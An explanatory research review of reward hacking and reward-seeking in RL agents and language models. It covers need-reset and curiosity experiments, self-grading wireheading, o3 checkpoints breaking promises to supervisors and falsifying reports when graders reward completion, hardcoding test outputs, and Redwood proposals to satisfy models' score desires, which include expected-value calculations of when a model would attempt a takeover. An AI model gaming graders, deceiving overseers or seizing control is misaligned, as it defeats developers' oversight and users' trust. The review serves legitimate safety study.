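Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Each setting was run 20 times for two million steps, changing only the random seed. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of its episodes near the end of training. Some runs used normalisation, which rescales the algorithm's estimates of how much better or worse each action was than expected.

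| Game | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, all settings | | | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

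With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. At the slower growth rate, adding a satisfaction reward raised this to all 20 runs when the agents had to earn it, but agents that could fill their own needs did worse than those with no satisfaction reward.

At first sight, this looks like the Lebowski theorem on a small scale. The agents had an easy way to satisfy their needs, and they didn't do the harder task. Their needs stayed low throughout, with an average drive between about 0.02 and 0.04, and they collected 93 to 96 percent of the maximum satisfaction reward.

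But the trained agents would have received much more reward by solving the game. A failed episode can't give more than 0.75, since it includes no task reward. Suppose an agent resets its needs at once and then reaches the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution in DoorKey. With Metoyer's discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal adds about 0.82. Together with the reset, that makes about 1.57, minus a small amount for needs that grow on the way. Metoyer searched for good solutions on 200 layouts of each game. On the least favourable DoorKey layout, the best solution found that used the reset still gave 1.46, compared with the trained agents' average of about 0.7.

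Metoyer calculated the optimal policy in a smaller, simplified version of DoorKey. It resets its needs once or twice and reaches the goal in 12 or 13 steps. This gains only 0.012 or 0.048 over the best route without resets, depending on how fast the needs grow. A sufficiently capable agent would thus behave rather like the one that quickly edits its counter and then goes back to making paperclips.

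### A failure to learn

The agents with the reset had therefore failed to learn which behaviour would bring the most reward, rather than choosing wisely between contentment and work. Their actions were close to random, so they weren't determinedly pursuing the reset either. Metoyer measured this randomness as entropy, which is highest, at 1.946, when an agent is equally likely to choose any of the seven actions. The median was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings. The agents picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent, and most episodes lasted almost until time ran out.

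An agent acting at random would choose the reset on about 14 percent of steps (one in seven). The trained agents chose it on 19 to 27 percent of steps when needs grew quickly, and on only 6 to 10 percent, less often than chance, when needs grew slowly. They had learned to adjust how often they chose the reset to how fast their needs grew, and little else.

Metoyer suggests an explanation. A random agent would press the reset about 91 times in a 640-step episode, so it would already receive nearly all the satisfaction reward available. Training could improve little except the timing of its resets. The frequent, immediate rewards for pressing might also make it harder for the agent to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal.

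The training records fit this explanation. In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 agents with the reset reached the goal at least once, and half of all the agents reached it within about the first 27,000 of their two million steps. Of the 77 that reached it but did not learn to solve the game reliably, only seven had made measurable progress before getting worse. The others seem to have reached the goal by accident and never learned from it. Metoyer didn't test the explanation directly, so it remains a hypothesis.

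Without the reset, some DoorKey agents exploited the satisfaction reward in another, much busier way. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pickup relieved their need to grasp. With normalisation on, none of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/160 a step, but nine did at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. This was also a bad strategy, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. A group that did this at a still faster growth rate lost more than 1.2 in satisfaction reward per episode. An observer might have mistaken this behaviour for an insatiable desire to handle keys.

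### A price on the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed amount from the agent's reward each time it used the reset. The table gives the results for DoorKey with normalisation on and needs that grow by 1/160 per step.

| Price of each reset | Runs solved | Share of steps spent on resets (median) | Episode length (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
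| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

The sharp change between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 makes sense if we multiply the penalty by the number of presses. At 0.01, the agents pressed reset about 27 times per episode, which lost them about 0.27 and still left a net gain from a satisfaction reward of up to 0.75. At 0.1, the same number of presses would have lost them 2.7. Pressing almost at random would then have lost more reward than it earned, so the agents could gain by learning a better strategy.

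Metoyer had predicted that only three of 20 runs would solve the game with the penalty of 0.1. All 20 did, although seven still used the reset at least once per episode on average. A small penalty was enough here because the agents, unlike a machine that can tamper with its effort meter, had no way to evade it.

### How far the result reaches

Metoyer trained agents on two small games with one algorithm and hardly varied its settings. One setting gives the agent a small bonus for acting randomly. The agents with the reset ended up acting almost at random, so a smaller bonus might have changed the result. All the experiments together took about 16 hours on one Apple computer, so other researchers could easily test a smaller bonus.

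Metoyer compared solving with failing on the 200 layouts only after the experiments had finished. The comparison also assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, while the trained agents saw only a small patch of it. Metoyer doesn't work out the best policy for an agent with that limited view. The proof of the 0.75 limit holds for any policy and any view, so this problem doesn't affect it.

Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before the runs, and the results did not support nine of them. One of these was that agents would also pick up and drop keys repeatedly in KeyCorridor, but by the end of training only one agent in 80 still did so regularly, and it solved the game anyway. But the main result carried over to the second game and was stronger there than Metoyer had expected.

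The experiment's most important limit as evidence about the Lebowski theorem is that the reset controlled only part of the agent's reward. Filling its needs didn't change the task reward, so the agent could always gain more by playing the game. An agent that could also set its task reward would have no such reason to play. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can get stuck on a reward even when that reward is bounded, but not what a capable agent would do once its entire reward was at the maximum.

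### A television and a drug

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that had to find a goal at the far end of a nine-room maze. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward, which was larger the worse they predicted what they would see next, typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents could not learn to predict the next channel, so there was no limit to the curiosity reward they could get by changing it. Learning became drastically slower, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if trained long enough.

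Like Metoyer's reset, the television gave the agents control over a reward unrelated to the task. But an agent can't learn to predict a random channel, so it can collect a curiosity reward from the television indefinitely. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that watching television can therefore maximise a curious agent's total reward. An agent that never leaves the television may be making the best choice as measured by its own reward, whereas Metoyer's agents were not.

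*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested an agent rewarded for prediction errors. Half the squares in the agent's grid always displayed the same image, and the other half displayed random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, its average error on the unchanging images was about 7.1. Guessing a value halfway between black and white for every pixel would have given an error of 7.07, so the agent had learned essentially nothing about the half of its world that it could have learned to predict. The paper proposes rewarding improvements in prediction instead. Random pixels then give no reward in the long run, because predictions of them can't improve. But an agent with this reward could eventually run out of things to learn, as one of Aslanides's agents did before it began wandering around its maze.

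Curiosity also gave agents a reason to stay alive, similar to the reason Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent had to protect itself. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying only sent the agent back to the beginning. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because they had seen the beginning many times and could predict it well. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually grew long enough to break the game's software.

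In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir tried to produce something like drug addiction in agents playing the game Snake. The player steers a snake that grows when it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. On an eight-by-eight board, an ordinary seed gave 20 points and made the snake one square longer. A "drug" seed gave more points but made the snake grow much faster, so it was harder to keep alive. In one version, the drug gave 120 points and added eight squares. The snake started four squares long, leaving 60 free. Growing to fill them by eating ordinary seeds would earn 1,200 points, while eating only drug seeds would earn about 900.

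Agents that trained with the drug scored lower than agents for which it had no effect, and stopped improving while the others continued. But they ate only slightly more drugs than ordinary seeds, and the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have settled on a mediocre strategy rather than become addicted. They also derive a condition that should guarantee addiction, and write that this version of the game satisfies it. But their formula requires the drug's reward to be more than 55 times that of a seed, and it was only six times. Addiction could still occur below that level, but the experiment is weak evidence that it did.

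*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found a stronger effect after altering agents' rewards to imitate several mental disorders. In a simulated 3D world, ordinary agents spent no time at a simulated drug. Agents with a simulated addiction spent between 63 and 78 percent of their time there, depending on the addiction's strength, but moved forward about as often as before. Changing the reward to imitate depression made agents move less but did not make them seek the drug. The addicted agents, like Olds's rats, were strongly attracted to an artificial reward but did not become inactive.

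## Do language models stop chasing a score they are guaranteed?

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a developer promised a model the top score on every task, a model that pursued only its score would have no reason to cheat. The promise would make no difference to a model that doesn't pursue its score. Turner argues that reward shapes a network without becoming its goal, which suggests that many models may not pursue their score.

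### Getting a high score and wanting one

A model that games its grader doesn't necessarily want a high score. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a simulated boat that earned reward by spinning in circles, although it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model that only wants a high score may still solve a problem honestly. It might see that it could pass a set of tests by writing the expected answers into its program, but decide not to because a grader would probably notice.

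We therefore can't infer much about a model's motive from how often it reward hacks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one of them, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty and the grader checks only the format of each answer, so a model that makes up an answer passes. In each of four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length exploited its grader more often than the earlier version, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 43 percent in the settings without coding and 301 percent in those with coding. Training evidently made the models more inclined to exploit graders, but either a desire for high scores or a collection of habits could explain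 this.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, that were given direct control of their reward. It begins with a short proof about an agent that maximises its return. In the proof, tampering always earns a reward of 1 per step, honest work earns at most r < 1, and γ is the discount factor.

- Tampering at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ).
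- Working honestly for one step and tampering ever after is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ).
- The difference is at least 1 − r, because 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1.

The agent therefore loses at least 1 − r by doing a single step of honest work, however patient it is. The proof assumes that the agent can tamper at any time, so it doesn't cover cases where the owners might stop the tampering.

In the experiment, the models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, the model answered and then gave itself a grade from 0 to 1, which became its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but an outside measure of the answer set its reward. After 500 rounds of training, the Llama model that set its own reward graded its summaries at about 0.95, although they scored about 0.05 for overlap with reference summaries. A Llama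 model that trained on the outside measure and never graded itself scored about 0.20. On this task, self-grades exceeded true scores by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. So more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward added about 0.37.

These results don't show that either model wanted reward, although they resemble the behavior the Lebowski theorem describes. The training algorithm strengthens whatever a model does in rounds with above-average reward, so it would produce high self-grades even in a model with no desires. Good summaries weren't rewarded, so Llama's bad ones don't show that it preferred less work. Mistral still scored about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Once nearly every grade was close to 1, no round earned much more than the average, and the algorithm had little left to strengthen.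 This would happen whether or not the model was content.

A smaller change to the set-up produced much more varied results. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a toy project, had Qwen3.5-2B rate its own answers from 0 to 9. Each rating set the reward for the answer, but the rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so the training didn't directly encourage high ratings. Across sixty runs from the same starting model, one model wrote that its answer deserved full marks, while others produced hyphenated nonsense or claims to have feelings.

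### Conflicting beliefs about the grader

To test whether a model tries to satisfy its grader, researchers can change what the model believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3. A model that writes a program in a certain style because users like that style should not switch when it learns that the grader rewards a different one.

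Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because a capable model may treat the prompt as a test. When the researchers tried it with GPT-5.5, the model interpreted the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on invented documents that present a claim as fact. For each claim, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as style guides, news articles and transcripts of company meetings. The documents describe what a grader or some other authority prefers, but never how a model responds, because the model could imitate the described response.

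One complication is that a model that learns about one authority's taste may draw conclusions about another's. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which European Union law preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python. The model reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and began to use list comprehensions. To prevent this, the researchers set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. They then calculated

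gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training.

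They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions per pair. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems but mixed on longer programming exercises.

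Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty instead. The model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
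|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise are about 68 times as high in the first column as in the second for the late checkpoint, but only about twice as high for the early one. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. It became far more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

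Some of the late checkpoint's written reasoning is consistent with this. In one example the researchers picked by hand, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, concluded that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

This is better evidence about motive than a count of hacks, because the copies differed only in what they had learned about the two authorities. But Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" for any model that acts on its beliefs about the grader. Such a model might pursue approval as an end in itself, or it might pursue something else and expect a low score to interfere, for example by leading developers to alter it. Their method can't distinguish these two motives, and a guaranteed score would satisfy only the first. The models also never had a chance to set their own scores, so we don't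 know what they would have done if they could.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks the models could pass by editing the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the training seems to have taught them something broader than those specific hacks.

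There are signs of the same thing inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which intervening against the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model was evidently using that representation to earn reward, but reward may have been only a means to another goal.

The increase during o3's training comes from a single run and may not happen everywhere. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have left it with little tendency to cater to graders, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable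 results, and warn that a null result on a new model could have either cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found their smallest increase in exploitation, 32 percent, in a pair of Olmo 3 models, which fits the first explanation. But they thought this unsurprising, because the earlier model had already been trained on other models' written reasoning.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

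Developers train models on many kinds of task, and a desire for reward is useful in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* examines one possible pressure, the variety of the training, in a toy model, and suggests that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough.

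A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has 1,000 successful training episodes, and each success strengthens whatever produced it by 2 percent. A local habit, such as a trick for one kind of puzzle, works only on that kind of task. Thinking about what the grader will reward works on every task, but starts out a million times weaker than any local habit.

| Kinds of task | Successes for each local habit | Growth of each local habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Final strength of reward-seeking compared with one habit |
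|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 million times | 400 million times | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 500 | 20,000 times | 400 million times | 0.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 times | 400 million times | 55 |

Reward-seeking never becomes as strong as the habit when there is only one kind of task, but when the same total amount of training is spread over ten kinds, it ends up far stronger than any of the habits.

However, a sincere wish to do what the user asked would also work on every kind of task, so variety favours both equally. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from tasks with faulty graders, where the intended answer scores badly. If 5 percent of the 1,000 episodes have faulty graders, reward-seeking succeeds 50 more times than the wish to help and grows about 2.7 times as much. If 20 percent do, it succeeds 200 more times and grows about 52 times as much. (The example ignores competition between the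 patterns, which would complicate the figures.) Developers who want varied training without reward-seeking therefore need to catch most of their faulty graders, which gets harder as they add tasks.

### Promising the model its score

If a model does want a high score, developers can easily give it one. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, 2026) proposes that they do so, as long as they don't catch the model undermining their control. It compares the desire for a score to hunger, which isn't a moral motive but is compatible with being a good person. Most people would lie or steal for food only if they had no honest way to get it. The hacked paperclip machine had reason to fight its owners because they wanted to reset its counter, whereas under Mallen's proposal the owners would fill the counter themselves.

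The usual alternative is to punish bad behaviour whenever developers find it. Mallen points out that this can select for models that are better at hiding it. A reward-seeking model learns to avoid behaviour that developers can detect, and each round of punishment leaves a model that pursues reward more carefully, until one is confident enough to seize control of its reward permanently.

The payment has to be large enough that the model wouldn't risk losing it. Mallen suggests finding the right amount by offering the model lotteries:

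1. Take a task like those the model will do in normal use.
2. Fix a neutral outcome, which is what the model gets if developers catch it undermining them. This could be the average reward from recent training.
3. Choose a fraction close to 1, such as 0.99.
4. Offer the model a choice between a guaranteed payment and a lottery. The lottery gives it a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most and otherwise the neutral outcome. Change the payment until the model is roughly indifferent between the two.
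5. Repeat this with other tasks, because a model may want different things when it is chatting and when it is programming.

Developers must actually run the lotteries and give the rewards they promise, or the model will learn that the promises are false. Once developers can predict the right reward for each kind of task, they give it throughout normal use, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

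For example, let the neutral outcome have a utility of 0 and the model's favourite cheap outcome a utility of 1. A model that is indifferent in step 4 values the guaranteed payment at 0.99. Suppose it thinks the developers have a 90 percent chance of keeping their promise, and that it will get the neutral outcome if they don't. Cooperating is worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. If the model tries to take over, it gets its favourite outcome with probability p and the neutral outcome otherwise, so the attempt is worth p. It should cooperate unless it thinks its chance of success is above 89.1 percent.

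Without the promise, the same model might expect an average of 0.6 from honest work, and would then attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 60 percent. A model certain that its developers would keep their word would attempt one only above 99 percent, while a model that thought there was an even chance they would do so would attempt one above 49.5 percent. So the developers' reputation for honesty can matter as much as the size of the promised reward.

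The method suits a model that cares separately about its score on each task, like an agent that counts only the reward from one episode. If a model instead wants its developers to store a copy of it permanently, for example, they can't honestly run a series of lotteries over that, because they will either store the copy or not. They would have to ask the model what it wants or pose hypothetical choices.

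Mallen tried a version of the offer on Claude Opus 4.6. The model could choose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for doing the task well, or a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In the first attempt it took the donation, but Mallen had accidentally made that option at least as good as the other. Mallen corrected the mistake for the second attempt, and the model declined to choose and denied having hidden preferences of this kind. Two conversations can't show whether that is true, and a model might deny wanting reward because it expects people to disapprove.

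### What could go wrong with the promise

A model has good reason to distrust a promise that its score is guaranteed. Its developers can give it false beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did with their invented documents, so its memory of being treated fairly is weak evidence that it was. Mallen adds that a model may be especially suspicious when its developers will soon no longer need its trust. Developers can make their commitments more credible by keeping them even in experiments, but the model may be unable to check whether they did.

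The calculation also assumes that a takeover would give the model nothing it values more than having its easily satisfied desires fully met. If it also had a larger ambition that made a successful takeover worth 10 instead of 1, it would attempt one whenever the chance of success was above about 8.9 percent. Satisfying the easily satisfied desires may even make things worse. Mallen considers a model whose motives are 90 percent easily satisfied and 10 percent ambitious. Once the easily satisfied motives are met, the ambitious ones determine most of the model's behaviour, although the others still give it more reason to avoid getting caught. Developers would therefore need evidence that nearly all of a model's unwanted desires are easy to satisfy, which is much harder to get than evidence that some of them are.

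A sufficiently powerful model could be sure of winning. If it put its chance of a successful takeover at 99.9 percent, a promise calibrated at 0.99 would not deter it. Mallen accepts that satisfying a vastly superhuman system's easily satisfied desires won't keep it under control. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly judges that many models of this type would be easy to satisfy, but that wildly superhuman ones would still pose an enormous risk. A weaker model might rebel too early because it overestimated its chances. The lotteries may not reveal this overconfidence, because they tell the model the odds, while a model planning a takeover has to estimate its own abilities.

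Critics of drafts of the proposal disagreed most about whether a satisfied model would still work hard. Some saw no reason it wouldn't, while others thought loss of effort would almost certainly ruin the idea. The answer depends on how much effort reduces the model's utility. Suppose another attempt to fix a failing program reduces utility by 0.05 and has a 50 percent chance of success. If success is worth a full point, the attempt gains 0.5 on average, so the model tries again. If the model is already guaranteed 0.99, success adds at most 0.01. The attempt then gains at most 0.005 on average, which is less than the 0.05 it loses, so the model gives up. If effort doesn't reduce utility, the model keeps trying in both cases.

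Mallen argues that a pure reward-seeker would keep working for the last hundredth of a point. If a model becomes lazy instead, its desire for reward probably doesn't guide its behaviour consistently enough to drive a competent takeover. This laziness is reassuring for safety, but it doesn't help a developer who needs the model to work. Developers could train the satisfied model to try harder, but the training might teach it to want more than the promised reward, much as people get used to a higher salary.

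Satisfying the model might also improve its work. Mallen compares a reward-seeking model to a hungry dog, which obeys eagerly while the trainer is watching and controls all the food, but is less reliable when the trainer can't see it or someone has spilled food nearby. Much of the work people most want from AI, such as research on AI safety, is hard to check. A model that no longer has to think about its grader might do that work more honestly, if it also wants to help.

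### A motive that is easy to satisfy

A guaranteed score won't affect hacking that has become a habit. A model might have learned to make a program exit early and report success whenever the tests are difficult, without reasoning about its score. It would keep doing this even after being told its score was guaranteed.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers teach the model a single, harmless desire to score well on its current task before reinforcement learning begins. When a faulty grader later rewards a hack, the training should strengthen that desire instead of a reflex or something worse, such as a long-term desire for power. The name comes from a dam's spillway, which lets excess water escape safely. After training, developers would satisfy the desire by telling the model that it will get the maximum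 score.

The proposal defines the score as whatever the developers' scoring rule would give the model's answer, not as a number stored in a register. A model that wants a high score in this sense is like a student who takes pride in work that deserves a good grade, even if the teacher writes down the wrong one. The student gains nothing by altering the teacher's records, and the model would likewise have no reason to tamper with a stored reward, though it would still exploit a bad scoring rule. Developers can satisfy this desire by changing the rule so that every answer gets a 1, provided that the model believes them when they say so.

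In the Lebowski argument, Bach's machine stops once it has its reward because it wants nothing else. Redwood Research expects a satisfied model to carry on because its other motives take over, so the plan depends on those motives being good. But a desire for score is enough by itself to earn full reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen that desire until few other motives are left. The model might also come to use some of its skills only in pursuit of a score, and would then stop using them once it was satisfied.

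### The first test

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* tested the idea on the model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers put an error into one of the tests for each programming problem, so that a correct program would fail. The prompt showed all the tests, so the model could get full reward by writing the expected outputs, including the wrong one, straight into its program.

The experiment had four stages.

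1. The model trained on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a mild desire for a score of 1 and no interest in anything higher. The documents explain that PRISM-4 may game a faulty test when its desire is unsatisfied, and concentrates on being helpful once its desire is satisfied.
2. The model then trained on 200 worked examples. In each, a prompt tells it that it is PRISM-4 and is unsatisfied, and it reasons about its desire for a score and decides to hack.
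3. Reinforcement learning followed, on 93 problems with faulty tests. The prompt again said that the model was unsatisfied.
4. Finally, the researchers gave the model 10 new problems and told it that its desire was satisfied.

They compared this with inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to hack during training and stop asking afterwards. Developers hope the model learns to hack only when asked.

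| Method | Rate of reward hacking in the final test |
|---|---|
| Documents and worked examples, then told its score is guaranteed | About 10% |
| The same without the worked examples | About 100% |
| General request to hack during training | About 50% |
| Specific request to write in the expected outputs during training | About 0% |

The specific request did best, but to write it, developers must know in advance which hack the model will find. If they do, they can often detect the hack and refuse to reward it. The comparison is also uneven because the models with the two requests had no preparation before reinforcement learning. Still, a fall to about 10 percent is large for a model that had learned to hack almost every time during training.

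### Did the guarantee satisfy a desire?

The model may have responded to the wording of the prompt without wanting a score. Throughout its training, the statement that it was unsatisfied appeared alongside hacking, so it could have learned to hack when it saw that statement and to solve the problem normally when it didn't. Commenters on the post suggested testing this by repeating the experiment with two unrelated phrases in place of the two descriptions. If the model still hacked after the first phrase and not after the second, a desire for a score would explain little of its behavior. Another suggestion was to change only a few words between the training prompt and the test prompt.

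The model trained without worked examples hacked just as much in the final test as in training, so changing the prompt isn't enough by itself. But the examples may have taught the link between wording and hacking. Before reinforcement learning began, the prepared model hacked about 40 percent of the time when the prompt called it unsatisfied and about 0 percent when the prompt called it satisfied. In a sample of the reasoning it trained on, the AI says it would write a correct program if it were satisfied. Højmark and colleagues took care to keep any description of a model's behaviour out of their documents, but the documents about PRISM-4 describe exactly what it does when satisfied. The model could have been playing a character whose habits it had read about.

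The unsatisfied model also hacked when the tests were correct and the problem was simple, which is further evidence that it did not really want a high score. An honest answer would have scored just as well, so an agent that wanted both a high score and to be helpful would have solved the problem. The researchers attribute the model's behaviour to the worked examples, which showed only hacking, and suggest adding examples in which an unsatisfied model gets full marks honestly.

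The preparation may have helped for a more mundane reason. The model already hacked 40 percent of the time, so reinforcement learning had to change it less to reach nearly 100 percent, and may therefore have changed its behavior on other prompts less. Many of the researchers' 95 runs fit this pattern, though some don't. The worked examples also used the same kind of hack as the later training. Developers of a real system wouldn't know every hack in advance, so a better test would prepare the model with easily spotted hacks and then check whether the effect extends to subtler ones.

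The experiment counted hacks and didn't measure whether a guaranteed score made the model less useful, which the researchers list as a question for later work. This experiment would have had difficulty answering it, because every training problem was faulty and the training taught the model nothing useful. A model that stopped hacking because it was no longer trying very hard would have had the same hack count as one that stopped because it wanted to help.
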